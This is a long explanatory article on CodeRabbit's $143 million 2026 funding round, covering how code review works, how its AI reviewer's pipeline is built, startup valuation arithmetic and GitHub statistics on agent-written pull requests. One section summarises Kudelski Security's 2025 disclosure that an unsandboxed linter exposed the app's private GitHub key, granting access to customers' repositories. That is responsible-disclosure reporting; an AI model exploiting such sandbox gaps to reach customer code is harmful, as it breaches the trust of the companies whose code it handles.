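# CodeRabbit's $143 Million Series C and the Business of Reviewing AI-Written Code

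## Pull requests, code review and how startups are priced

On 12 August 2026 CodeRabbit, a San Francisco company whose software reviews changes to code, announced that it had raised $143 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The investment firms Atomico, of London, and Smash Capital led the round, and BMW's venture arm and the software company Datadog joined it. According to Verdict, the money will pay for international expansion, research and product development. Reuters reported that the investors are betting that companies will need more help monitoring and fixing the surge of code produced by AI tools.

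Understanding the deal requires some knowledge of how programmers check each other's work and how investors price a company whose shares don't trade on a stock market.

### From an edit to a merge

When somebody signs in to a website that keeps its users logged in, the site gives their browser a refresh token, a piece of data that the browser can present later to start a new session without asking for the password again. Tokens usually have an expiry time, because a thief could use a stolen token that never expired almost like a password. A developer might forget to check the expiry time when writing the function that starts the new session. The function would still pass tests that only use fresh tokens, but it would also accept a token stolen last year.

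CodeRabbit's home page, *Governance & Control for Agentic Development*, uses this bug as its example. The faulty line, `return issueSession(payload.userId);`, starts a session for whichever user ID is in the token, without further checks.

The developer writes that line on a branch, a separate version of the code where unfinished work can't disturb anyone else's, and saves it in steps called commits. The developer then opens a pull request. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, defines this in *Pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The proposal has its own page with a description of the change, a discussion, and the diff, which shows each added line with a plus sign and each removed line with a minus sign. Automated checks also try to build the program and run any tests the team has written.

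A colleague now reads the diff and can attach a comment to any line. In the home-page example, the comment is labeled "Major" and is a request that the developer reject expired tokens before issuing a session. It includes a one-line fix, `if (payload.expiresAt <= Date.now()) return null;`, which stops the function without starting a session if the expiry time has arrived. CodeRabbit's software generated this comment, but a human reviewer would leave the same sort of note in the same place.

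In the usual workflow, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the reviewer then approves the pull request, rejects it or asks for revisions. If the reviewer asks for revisions, the developer commits the correction to the same branch, which automatically updates the pull request, and the reviewer looks again. After approval, somebody merges the change into the main codebase, and from there it goes out to users. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a useful comment can lead to an incomplete fix, and that a later change can undo a fix that worked.

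Both the author and the reviewer of a pull request can be software. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps and can open pull requests itself. The Next Web's *CodeRabbit raised $143m to read the code AI wrote* describes agents that work for hours at a time with barely any human involvement. CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer, which is software that uses language models to comment on pull requests, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

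### What review is for

Code review began as a meeting. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal inspection in which a small team with assigned roles went through a program together, led by a moderator. According to Kamalı and colleagues, Fagan reported catching up to 80% of errors in some cases before testing began. But the meetings took a lot of time, and later research found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone. Contributors to open-source projects lived all over the world and couldn't meet, so they reviewed each other's changes by email. GitHub launched in 2008 and made the pull request popular.

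Catching bugs is the most common reason programmers give for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% put finding defects first. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning making code more readable and consistent without changing what it does. Far fewer put sharing knowledge (8%) or keeping the team informed (9%) first, although both came up often in interviews.

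When Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 real review comments by subject, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% proposed improvements such as better readability. Most of the defect comments dealt with small logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an "if" statement. Five of the 570 comments were about security, so it would have been fairly unusual for a reviewer to catch the missing expiry check.

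This was one company more than a decade ago, but other counts show a similar pattern. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of two open-source projects in which 75% of the changes that came out of review concerned maintainability, or how easy the code is to understand and change later, and 25% concerned what the program does. Counting comments does understate the value of catching defects, because one comment that stops a thief getting into users' accounts may be worth more than fifty about variable names.

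Google introduced code review for reasons other than finding bugs. For *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) interviewed the early employee who had introduced the practice there. The employee said the main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and a second was to make sure that more than one person knew each part of the system. The researchers also asked 44 engineers about a change of theirs that had just been reviewed. Two said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable.

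*Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports similar views among people who write scientific software. In its survey, 85% of respondents agreed at least somewhat that review reduces bugs, and about 92% that it makes code more maintainable. One respondent noted that review exposes at least one other person to the code. That benefit isn't guaranteed when software does the reviewing, because a team learns nothing from comments that none of its members read.

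### Why it was slow

Much of the time a code review takes is spent waiting. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) gives 24 hours as the normal expected response time in industry. According to the guidance for contributors to Linux, the open-source operating system, an answer may take more than a week in busy periods. Sadowski and colleagues compared median times for the whole review process, which were under 4 hours at Google and roughly 15 to 20 hours at AMD, in the Chrome OS project and in three Microsoft projects. Google's changes were small, with a median of 24 modified lines, and usually needed only one reviewer.

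Even at Google, reading the code accounted for the smaller part of the delay. The median developer there reviewed 4 changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week on review, which suggests roughly 40 minutes per change, though dividing medians gives only an estimate. The rest of the delay came from the reviewer being in a meeting, asleep, or busy with their own code. Response time was Microsoft developers' top concern about review, according to research that *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) cites.

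Reading a diff is hard because it shows what changed but leaves out most of what the reviewer needs to judge the change. To decide whether the login function is safe, a reviewer has to know what `issueSession` does and whether another part of the program has already checked the token. "Understanding the code takes most of the reviewing time," a tester told Bacchelli and Bird, and 91% of the programmers they surveyed said that unfamiliar files take longer. Authors often don't supply this context. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study of 333,001 GitHub pull requests in which 34% had an empty description.

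The best reviewer is somebody who already knows the code, but a team may have only one or two such people, and requests pile up on them. Kamalı and colleagues write that overloaded reviewers tend to comment "LGTM" (looks good to me) and approve the change without much of a look, so a pull request can be approved without anyone having read it properly.

### Fixed rules and language models

Programmers automated part of this reading long before language models arrived. Static analysis checks code against fixed rules without running it. The most common static analysis tools are linters, which look mostly for untidy style and simple mistakes. More elaborate tools trace how data moves through a program. In an SQL injection attack, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a form field and tries to make the site run them. A static analysis tool can follow the text from the form through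 the code and warn programmers if it reaches a database query without being made safe first.

*Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, lists SQL injection among the flaws that such tools identify well, and authentication problems and faulty access control among those that are difficult to find automatically. The guide also warns of many false positives, which in code review are comments about problems that do not exist. Google considered these damaging enough to add a "Not useful" button to every automated comment. Sadowski and colleagues report that Google's engineers fix or disable any analyser that collects too many clicks on that button.

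Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, examined how many security flaws fixed rules could catch, supposing an ideal analyser. They took 50 flaws that had become public between September 2025 and March 2026 and judged whether a general pattern could describe each one. A pattern could describe 22 of them, and another 7 if a person first marked the places where untrusted data enters or where it could do harm. The remaining 21, or 42%, fitted no pattern because they depended on things like who ought to have permission to do what in that particular application. The sample is small and the sorting involves judgement, but that is a large share for even a perfect tool to miss.

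The missing expiry check is probably one of the harder cases. The line is valid code, and nothing in a general-purpose rule links `expiresAt` to `issueSession`. A team could write its own rule requiring the check, but someone would have to anticipate the mistake.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, needs no such rule. It has learned from enormous quantities of code and ordinary text. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) describes an important advantage of such models: they can potentially catch errors that nobody has programmed a pattern for. They can also use names and comments, which most static tools make little use of, as clues to what the code is supposed to do.

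Liu and Böhme's own example is also about logging in. A learning site called PolarLearn returned the same error message whether a visitor had typed an unknown email address or a wrong password. This is standard practice, and the developer presumably did it to keep strangers from finding out which addresses have accounts. But the program scrambled the password for comparison only when the account existed. Scrambling takes time, so an attacker could find out which accounts existed by timing the replies. Liu and Böhme have a language model identify what the code does and what the developer must have believed, then assess whether that belief is reasonable and under what conditions it would fail. For the refresh token, the belief is that any token reaching this function is still valid, but nothing in the function ensures that.

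A review comment warning that a function accepts expired tokens is a false positive if the code that calls the function has already rejected them. Liu and Böhme stress that whether a function is vulnerable often depends on such context. Language models also sometimes make false statements, and *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) objects that many systems treat a model's output as the final conclusion without checking it independently. For simpler jobs such as enforcing style rules, a comparison cited in *Checkstyle+* (2025) found linters more accurate and reliable overall than language models, though the models did better where a rule depended on context.

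### Funding rounds, valuations and recurring revenue

A startup like CodeRabbit raises money in funding rounds. In each round it sells new shares to investors, mostly venture capital funds, and spends the proceeds on growing. The first substantial round is often called the seed round, and later rounds are lettered in order as Series A, Series B, Series C and so on. No letter corresponds to a set amount of money.

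Each funding round sets a value for the whole company. Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines the pre-money valuation as the company's value before the new investment, and the post-money valuation as that figure plus the new funds. Perkins Coie, another law firm, calculates the pre-money valuation by multiplying the price of one new share by the number of shares before the round.

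Suppose a hypothetical company has 8 million shares and investors agree to pay $10 for each new share, so its pre-money valuation is $80 million. They buy 2 million new shares for $20 million. The company now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $100 million, and the new investors own a fifth of it. CodeRabbit's $1.5 billion valuation is also post-money. The Next Web reports that its chief executive, Harjot Gill, gave the figure to the news service Axios Pro.

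In the example, investors paid $20 million for a fifth of the company, and the $100 million valuation is that price multiplied by five. The share count normally covers every share that could exist under the company's current commitments, including those set aside for future employees, so part of the $100 million is the value of shares that nobody owns yet.

Investors in software companies usually judge whether such a price is high by comparing it with annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force at a given moment. If the invented company has 1,000 customers who each pay $5,000 a year, its ARR is $5 million and its $100 million post-money valuation is 20 times ARR.

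ARR is a snapshot, so it can differ a good deal from the money that came in over the year. Suppose 500 of those customers signed up in the last week of December. ARR on the 31st counts them in full, although the company has earned almost nothing from them, and if they all cancel in January, ARR falls by half. A fast-growing company's ARR is therefore well above its revenue for the past year. Growth is also why investors agree to pay 20 times ARR. An investor who expects ARR to double within a year can think of that price as ten times next year's ARR.

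## 2023 to 2025: CodeRabbit's founding and how its reviewer works

### A weekend project at FluxNinja

Harjot Gill had started two companies before CodeRabbit, both with his brother Tanveer. The first, Netsil, came out of his research at the University of Pennsylvania. Large websites often consist of many small programs that send each other requests, and Netsil's software monitored those requests to determine how well each program was performing. Nutanix, a cloud-computing company, bought Netsil, and Gill stayed for a few years before starting FluxNinja. Its product protected websites from surges in traffic, such as those on Black Friday, by holding back the less important requests.

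FluxNinja did badly. In Screaming in the Cloud's *Conversations at the Intersection of AI and Code with Harjot Gill*, a 2025 podcast episode that CodeRabbit sponsored, Gill explained that FluxNinja had bet on the service mesh, a networking technology that never became mainstream. He had also noticed that its 15 or so remote employees were struggling to release code quickly. They had GitHub Copilot, which then mostly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and they kept their pull requests small, but Gill remembers code review as "a very massive bottleneck".

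Around the time ChatGPT came out, Gill spent a weekend getting language models to review code, and they found small problems that existing linters missed. CodeRabbit began as a separate company in 2023 and then absorbed FluxNinja, whose technology for limiting requests now protects CodeRabbit's free service from abuse. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI code review startup CodeRabbit raises $16M* (2024), Gill's co-founder, Gur Singh, had most recently led the engineering and product teams at Alegeus Technologies, a health-payments software company. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) dates the reviewer's release to 19 September 2023.

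If Gill remembers correctly, CodeRabbit began as a response to ordinary delays that programmers had complained about for years, not to a surge in AI-written code. An AI reviewer might therefore have found buyers even if coding agents had never become popular.

The early product annoyed many of those buyers. A language model asked to find problems will nearly always report some, whether or not they matter. Gill said on the podcast that noisy, nitpicking comments led to "a lot of cancellations", and that much of the company's engineering went into deciding which of the model's comments were worth a developer's attention.

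CodeRabbit also gave the reviewer away to open-source projects. Gill told the investor Auren Hoffman, in *CodeRabbit CEO Harjot Gill on software's new bottleneck*, that he took the idea partly from the security company Snyk. Anybody could read the reviews on a public project and judge them, which was better advertising than claims on a website. The people who maintain such projects also needed the help, because checking code sent by strangers is thankless work. CodeRabbit could study what happened in each public review and use it to improve the product for paying customers. Gill is still puzzled by the reviewer's early success in Japan, where users wrote about 30 blog posts on it although the company had no staff there.

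### The money raised before 2026

CodeRabbit announced its $16 million Series A, led by the venture firm CRV, on 13 August 2024. *CodeRabbit announces $16M Series-A funding led by CRV* (Putrevu, 2024) reported that annual recurring revenue had passed $1 million in less than a year. The GitHub app had more than 16,000 installations, and over 10,000 developers used it on an average day. SiliconANGLE reported more than 600 paying customers. Olivier Pomel, the chief executive of Datadog, was one of the individual investors, and Datadog joined the Series C two years later.

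Putrevu, who wrote the company's announcement, said CodeRabbit had reached these figures on a "bootstrapped budget", which usually means without outside investors. But Hoffman's firm, Flex Capital, invested in a seed round. McKay, in *CodeRabbit Secures $16M in Series A Funding, Expands AI-Powered Code Review Capabilities*, put total funding after the Series A at just under $20 million, which leaves a little under $4 million for the seed.

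The $60 million Series B followed on 16 September 2025. Scale Venture Partners led the round, Nvidia's venture arm joined, and CodeRabbit gave the valuation as $550 million. In its press release, CodeRabbit reported more than 8,000 paying customers, tenfold revenue growth in a year and $88 million raised in total. The known rounds add up to about $80 million. The release lists Harmony Partners and Pelion Venture Partners as existing investors, but neither was among the named investors of 2024, so they probably put in most of the missing $8 million between the two rounds.

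Sacra's *CodeRabbit*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts ARR at more than $15 million in September 2025. This fits the company's claim of tenfold growth from a little over $1 million. It also means investors valued the company at up to 37 times ARR. They were paying for fast growth, since Sacra estimates that ARR had tripled from about $5 million in April.

The average customer stayed small. Dividing ARR by the number of paying customers gives roughly $1,700 a year in 2024 and $1,900 in 2025. These estimates are rough because the company gave every figure as a minimum, but they suggest that CodeRabbit grew almost entirely by signing up more small teams rather than by selling more to each. At the $24 per developer per month that Sacra lists for the Pro plan in 2026, $1,900 a year pays for six or seven developers. In Data Phoenix's *Inside CodeRabbit*, an interview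 from October 2025, the company's product marketer Sahil Bansal said that most early customers had fewer than about 50 developers, and that some newer ones had more than a thousand.

The Series B press release also included a testimonial from a manager at Groupon, who said the average time from code review to production, when users get the new code, had fallen from 86 hours to 39 minutes after Groupon adopted CodeRabbit. The press release has no details on how Groupon measured this. The period includes every step between review and production, so other changes at Groupon could account for part of the drop.

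### One pull request, step by step

Suppose the developer who forgot to check the refresh token's expiry time works at a company that uses CodeRabbit. When she opens the pull request, GitHub notifies CodeRabbit, and a small program checks the company's subscription and puts the job in a queue. Giannini and Gill (2025), in *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs*, describe the system that processed queued jobs as of April 2025. It ran on Google's cloud service, where Giannini is a product director. At busy times, up to ten requests arrived every second, and more than 200 rented machines processed them. A review often took 10 to 20 minutes.

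The machine that picks up the job first clones the repository, copying all the project's files, and then installs the outside libraries the project needs. It copies everything even when the developer has changed only one function, because the diff can't show whether some other part of the program has already rejected expired tokens. According to CodeRabbit's *The art and science of context engineering for AI code reviews* (2025), the system saves effort by skipping files that no person needs to read, such as automatically generated ones. When the developer adds a correction, it reviews only what has changed since the last review.

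Next the software builds a code graph, a map of which parts of the program use which others. Gill contrasts this with code-completion tools, which search a project for passages that look similar to the one on the screen. Similar passages help a tool imitate the project's style, but a reviewer needs the passages that a change can affect, which may look nothing like the changed code. For the login function, the graph would show every place that passes it a token.

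The code graph matters most when a change breaks something in another file. The AI Engineer's *How CodeRabbit Actually Works*, a newsletter article from June 2026, gives an invented example in which a developer tidies up a payment function and changes the type of result it returns. Code three files away still relies on the old type, so the checkout page crashes. Two human reviewers had approved the change without opening that file, because it wasn't in the diff.

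The machine also runs ordinary static analysis, with more than 20 linters and security scanners in April 2025 and more than 40 by October. These tools are enough for some mistakes. In *How CodeRabbit's Agentic Code Validation helps with code reviews*, Szyszka (2025) gives the examples of unused variables, attempts to use a value that may not be there, and passwords left in the code. The tools produce more warnings than a language model can usefully sort through, so the system passes on only the most important ones. A warning about the missing expiry check would probably not be among them.

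To judge whether code does the right thing, a reviewer has to know what the developer was trying to do. CodeRabbit looks for this in the description of the pull request and in any linked issue, a note in a tracking system such as Jira that describes a bug to fix or a feature to build. If the issue says "log users out after 30 days", a reviewer has reason to look for an expiry check. Without this information, the system can't tell when code runs without errors but does only part of what somebody asked for. The method depends on what people write down, and they often leave the description empty.

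A team's habits are harder to find in writing, so CodeRabbit stores what it calls learnings, which are sentences in ordinary language about how the team wants its code reviewed. CodeRabbit's *Knowledge base overview* gives the example of a developer who replies to the reviewer, telling it to always enforce camelCase, a naming style that puts a capital in the middle, as in `userId`. In Bansal's example, the reviewer recommends a shorter way of importing code from other files, a developer answers that the team doesn't want it, and the reviewer stops recommending it. Lin and colleagues add that some learnings come from the software's own refinements, without a developer stating them.

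CodeRabbit stores learnings in a vector database, which searches by meaning, so it can find a relevant learning that shares no words with the new code. It loads the relevant learnings each time it prepares to add a comment. Depending on the customer's settings, learnings apply to one repository or to the whole organisation. They let the reviewer catch breaches of a team's own conventions and avoid repeating advice that is sound in general but wrong for that team.

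A learning can also spread a mistake. If a developer tells CodeRabbit that another part of the program always rejects expired tokens, and somebody removes that part a year later, the stored learning becomes false. It could still stop CodeRabbit from warning the team about a missing expiry check.

A language model's knowledge stops at the date its training data ends. If a library's makers have since renamed a function or published a security fix, the model may flag correct code as wrong or approve code that has become dangerous. The system can therefore search the web during a review for current documentation or, in Bansal's example, the latest security patch.

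All this material goes into the prompt, the text that a language model receives. CodeRabbit wrote in July 2025 that its prompts contain on average as much context as code. The company does not train its own large models. Gill said in August 2025 that it used six or seven from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it assigns different models to simpler and harder files. On the first pass, the models may raise 20 or 30 concerns. This is when they first detect mistakes in logic and race conditions, in which two simultaneous operations interfere with each other. A model would also raise the expiry check at this stage if it detects that the function assumes every token is still valid.

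Many of the concerns are wrong, so a verification agent checks them. It writes and runs short scripts that open files and search the code, then uses the results to decide what to look at next, for up to ten rounds according to Bansal. For the login function, one script might list every place that calls it, and the next might search those places for a comparison with `expiresAt`. The agent should drop the comment if every caller already rejects expired tokens; otherwise it keeps the comment and can name the unprotected route. The same searches can catch a comment that recommends a function that doesn't exist.

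Most of this testing is reading more code. The scripts that Giannini and Gill describe navigate the project and extract information from it, rather than starting the program and logging in with an old token to see what happens. A search can also miss the relevant code. If a caller does the check in a function named `isStillFresh`, a search for `expiresAt` may find nothing, and the agent could wrongly conclude that the check is missing. *How CodeRabbit Actually Works* warns that an empty search result usually means the agent looked in the wrong place.

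CodeRabbit posts the remaining comments on the relevant lines of the pull request, along with a summary of the change. Many include a suggested fix that the developer can apply directly or paste into a coding agent. The developer can also see which commands the verification agent ran, or reply to dispute a comment. Lin and colleagues later studied thousands of these replies to find out how developers received the comments.

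The order of the main steps is fixed, and the models choose freely only within some of them. CodeRabbit's *Pipeline AI vs agentic AI for code reviews* calls this a hybrid. One reason to limit an agent's freedom is that its errors build on each other. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten dependent steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Another reason is cost, because CodeRabbit charges a flat monthly price per developer, and a model that explores a large project for hours could cost more than the customer pays. Gill says the company avoids selling at a loss by choosing the models itself and engineering the whole system to keep costs down.

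The results still vary, and Gill says that two reviews of the same change would look different. He compares the system to human reviewers, who also miss things. This variation is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on the system completely. In SiliconANGLE's *CodeRabbit gets $60M to fix AI-generated code quality* (2025), the analyst Holger Mueller said the company would be under pressure to guarantee AI-written code "day in, day out, without making any mistakes", which no reviewer built this way can do.

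### What CodeRabbit had added by 2026

Most of the steps above were in place by the end of 2025. The biggest gap was that a review covered one repository at a time, while many companies split a product across several. For example, the login service might be in one repository and the phone app that uses it in another. If a developer renames a field in the login service's replies, the app will stop working even if everything in the login service's repository is consistent. According to CodeRabbit's *Knowledge Base overview*, customers can now link related repositories so that the reviewer can catch such mismatches. They have to set this up themselves, whereas learnings and web search are on by default.

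Other changes were smaller. According to CodeRabbit's *Code review overview*, the reviewer uses more than 50 linters and scanners. The AI Engineer describes a planning model that divides each review into specific jobs, such as checking that a new part of a website requires users to log in, and a separate judge model that discards findings it can't support. The article also reports that the agent can run the project's tests against the change, and that the first comments arrive within one to five minutes.

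When CodeRabbit launched, a person read its comments and fixed the code. Gill told Hoffman in 2026 that coding agents increasingly do both, and that his own agent keeps revising its work until CodeRabbit finds no more problems. If the feature is low-risk, he may then release it without asking another person.

CodeRabbit's own agents now write code too, including fixes for failed automated checks. This is slightly at odds with Gill's argument that companies should buy review from someone other than the maker of their coding agent. He reasons that an agent rarely questions decisions it has just made, so the review needs a fresh session with different instructions. CodeRabbit can review its own agents' code that way, but it can no longer claim that it only reviews the code it checks and has no part in writing it. CodeRabbit then began releasing products that rank changes, explain them and scan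 for security flaws in August 2026.

### Access to customers' code and the flaw of January 2025

CodeRabbit needs read access to review a private repository and write access to apply suggested fixes. In 2025 it asked customers on GitHub for both, either for all of an organisation's repositories or for a selected list. The system also has to run software on code written by strangers, some of whom may be hostile, so reviews take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep anything harmful from reaching the rest of CodeRabbit's systems.

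An attacker who breaks into an AI code reviewer may get every customer's code, rather than a single company's, and the chance to alter it. Many of those customers publish software that other people install, so a malicious change could spread widely before anybody noticed.

On 24 January 2025, researchers at the Swiss firm Kudelski Security told CodeRabbit that they had found a way into its production system. In *How we exploited CodeRabbit*, published that August, they wrote that they had obtained the private key CodeRabbit's app uses to identify itself to GitHub. Anyone with the key could read and change the code in any repository that customers had opened to the app, including private ones. The app had more than 80,000 installations.

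Kudelski put the number of accessible repositories at one million. This is probably too high, because the researchers took the number from CodeRabbit's website and acknowledged that it likely included projects on GitLab and other services, which the GitHub key wouldn't have given access to. Even a fraction of a million would still have been a very large breach. The researchers say they stopped after confirming the access on a couple of installations.

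The vulnerability arose because one of the linters had been running outside CodeRabbit's existing sandbox, Gill wrote in the company's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025). CodeRabbit switched the linter off within an hour, replaced the relevant keys and passwords within three, and had the linter running inside the sandbox within twelve. An audit found no other tool running outside it. CodeRabbit then added automatic checks that stop its engineers from deploying a service without the sandbox. Kudelski praised the speed of the response and noted that other companies it had contacted about security problems never answered.

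Gill headed the response "No customer data was accessed", but the investigation found only no evidence of access, which is a narrower claim. Outsiders can't check the records behind that finding. Investors don't seem to have been put off, since the Series B came four weeks after the flaw became public.

Kudelski also recommended limiting which outside addresses the sandboxed tools could contact, to make it harder for a future intruder to send anything out. Gill said on the podcast that August that the sandboxes had internet access, but that the company blocked them from reaching its internal services. Some access is hard to avoid when a review involves downloading libraries and looking things up. Customers who don't want their code on CodeRabbit's servers can run the whole system on their own machines. For everyone else, Bansal said, CodeRabbit deletes its copy of the code after seven days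 without a new review, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic forbid them to train models on it.

In 2025 the app couldn't change workflow files, which tell GitHub what to run automatically when the code changes, and Kudelski noted that this limited what a thief could do directly. CodeRabbit now asks for permission to write those files so that its agents can repair failed checks when a developer asks. Someone who stole the same key today could therefore do more damage than in January 2025.

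## 2025 to mid-2026: do coding agents produce more code than people can read?

CodeRabbit's case to investors rests on the volume of code being produced. In *Code is abundant. Judgment is scarce*, which announced the Series C, Gill and Singh (2026) wrote that agents produce more than people have time to understand and that backlogs of pull requests keep growing. They cited figures showing that GitHub was on pace to record 14 times more commits in 2026 and that agents opened 35% of pull requests at companies in the 90th percentile of coding-agent adoption. Both figures come from other companies, and neither measures the number of reviews or the hours people spend on them.

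### The commit and pull-request figures

The figure of 14 comes from Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 4 April, Daigle wrote that GitHub had 1 billion commits in 2025 and was now getting 275 million a week, which is about 14 billion a year. He correctly predicted that growth wouldn't stay linear. GitHub counted 34.3 billion commits in the year to 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

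The 1 billion figure for 2025 is the weak part of the comparison. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* uses "pushes" in its title and "commits" in its text for the same number. A push uploads one or more commits from a developer's machine to GitHub. The total also covers September 2024 to August 2025 rather than the calendar year, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, which gives nearly 100 million commits for August 2025 alone.

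GitHub's engineers later counted 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, which they said was more than five times the September 2025 figure. That implies well over a billion commits in September 2025, compared with nearly 100 million the month before. Commits did not grow more than tenfold in a month, so the two counts must cover different things. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) gives another total for 2025, close to 5 billion. Xu, Zamora and colleagues wrote it for the UN's intellectual property agency, and one of them works at GitHub. The total covers only public projects but includes commits both sent and received.

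Daigle's 14-fold figure therefore probably comes from dividing a count of commits by a much narrower count. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reported that when GitHub compared matching counts in October, commits had grown about sixfold in a year and merged pull requests fourfold. The multiplier that CodeRabbit repeated was therefore too high, even though the forecast of 14 billion commits was far too low.

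The number of merged pull requests is a better guide to reviewers' work than the number of commits, because a colleague usually reviews a pull request as a whole. GitHub users merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month in the year to August 2025, 23% more than the year before. GitHub (2026) reports that the monthly peak had reached 90 million by April 2026, and that work by agents began to accelerate sharply in the second half of December 2025. Users merged 1.3 billion in the year to September 2026, or about 108 million a month.

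GitHub sells a coding agent, so it has a reason to publicise numbers like these. But the traffic also harmed GitHub. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* describes an outage of more than seven hours in August that GitHub blamed on a new peak in traffic. GitHub added 4 million processor cores during the year to keep up, but no software company can add reviewers at that rate.

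The Next Web attributes the 35% to Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams. The figure is for the 90th percentile, so most companies will have been below it. Across GitHub, however, the share of pull requests opened by agents rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, when agents opened 110 million. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same share from the conference at which GitHub launched a new system for running its coding agent.

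Pull requests that GitHub didn't credit to an agent also rose, from roughly 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Some of those probably contain AI-written code that developers submitted under their own names. These estimates come from subtracting agents' pull requests from the total. In September, agents began 110 million of at most 275 million pull requests. That was about six times their March figure, so they began about 18 million of the roughly 108 million in March.

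The fourfold rise in merges conflicts with the simplest version of CodeRabbit's claim, because merges couldn't have quadrupled if a person had to read every change carefully and people were already at their limit. Some teams presumably had time to spare, and many pull requests belong to personal projects where nobody else would have read them. But many of the others must have been merged with less human reading per change, or none.

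### Why reviews slow down before a team is full

Suppose a team can review 10 pull requests a day and receives 8 on average. It can still fall behind, because pull requests don't arrive evenly. If 5 arrive on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, the reviewers finish halfway through Monday but can't use the spare hours to review Tuesday's pull requests, so 5 are left over on Tuesday night.

From then on, a team that receives 8 pull requests a day can review 2 extra and clears the leftovers in two and a half days. A team that receives 9.5 a day can review only half of one extra, so the same leftovers take ten days to clear, and another busy Tuesday will probably come before then.

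The simplest standard model of a queue assumes that arrivals and review times both vary at random. In that model, the average time in days from submission to finished review is 1 divided by daily capacity minus daily arrivals. With capacity for 10 reviews a day and 8 submissions arriving, that is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day.

| Pull requests received per day | Average time until review is finished | Average number waiting or under review |
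|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | keeps rising | grows by 2 a day |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 pull requests a day, the delay becomes four times as long, although the team still reviews everything it receives. At 12 a day, the queue keeps growing. After a working year of 250 days, it would hold about 500 pull requests, and a new one would wait 50 working days for review.

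Real teams prevent this by skimming, approving changes they haven't read, closing old pull requests, or telling people to stop letting agents open so many. Too much code may therefore lead to less thorough reviews rather than longer waits, and a study that measures only waiting time would miss that.

The same arithmetic gives the best argument for buying an AI reviewer. If it cuts the time people spend on each pull request by a fifth, the team's capacity rises from 10 a day to 12.5. A team that receives 12 a day then has a stable queue with an average delay of two days. But a reviewer whose comments take more time to check than they save lengthens the delay, and a small loss of capacity can lengthen it a lot when the team is already near its limit. If capacity drops from 10 to 9.6 for the team that receives 9.5 a day, the average delay rises from two days to ten.

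Gill told Hoffman that CodeRabbit itself had more than 1,000 open pull requests after launching an agent that proposes code changes in response to system alerts and customer support tickets. CodeRabbit automates its reviews, so a shortage of reviews can't fully explain the backlog. Gill said that even deciding what to ship had become difficult. Somebody still has to decide whether the company wants a change after an AI reviewer reports that it works.

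Gill also told Hoffman that software engineers, especially senior ones, spent 20 to 25% of their time on review before generative AI, and spend much more now. He gave no source. The median developer in the 2018 study of Google spent 2.6 hours a week on review, or about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. Senior engineers probably do more than the median, and Google keeps its changes small, but Gill's figure looks high for engineers overall.

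### How long agents' pull requests wait, and who reads them

Pull requests took longer to merge as agents spread. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) traced the history of 2,860 public GitHub repositories that had received pull requests from both agents and people. The median time from opening to merge rose from about 5 hours in May 2025 to about 8 hours in early 2026 for human-written pull requests, and from roughly 20 minutes to between 2 and 3 hours for agent-written ones.

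Much of the rise for agents may come from developers taking more care. In mid-2025, developers merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review, which takes little time. By February 2026, they did this with only about 12%, slightly less than the roughly 14% for people's pull requests.

That explanation doesn't work for people's own pull requests, because the share merged without review hardly changed over the period. One would expect the extra three hours if reviewers had more to do, but they are weak evidence that agents caused the delay. Every repository in the sample had agents, so there is no comparison group, and the time to merge includes waiting for tests and the author's corrections as well as for a reviewer.

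The 8-hour figure is about half the 15 to 20 hours that Sadowski and colleagues quoted from older research on AMD, Chrome OS and Microsoft projects, so it isn't a sign of collapse either, though projects vary a lot. The more serious problem is that the measure covers only pull requests that somebody eventually merged, so it would leave out CodeRabbit's thousand open ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. Reviewers may still have read some of these, since they can approve a change without commenting. The gap could also mean that agents' changes are simpler or that people care less about them. Developers seem to choose what to check. In projects that merged some changes without review, they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

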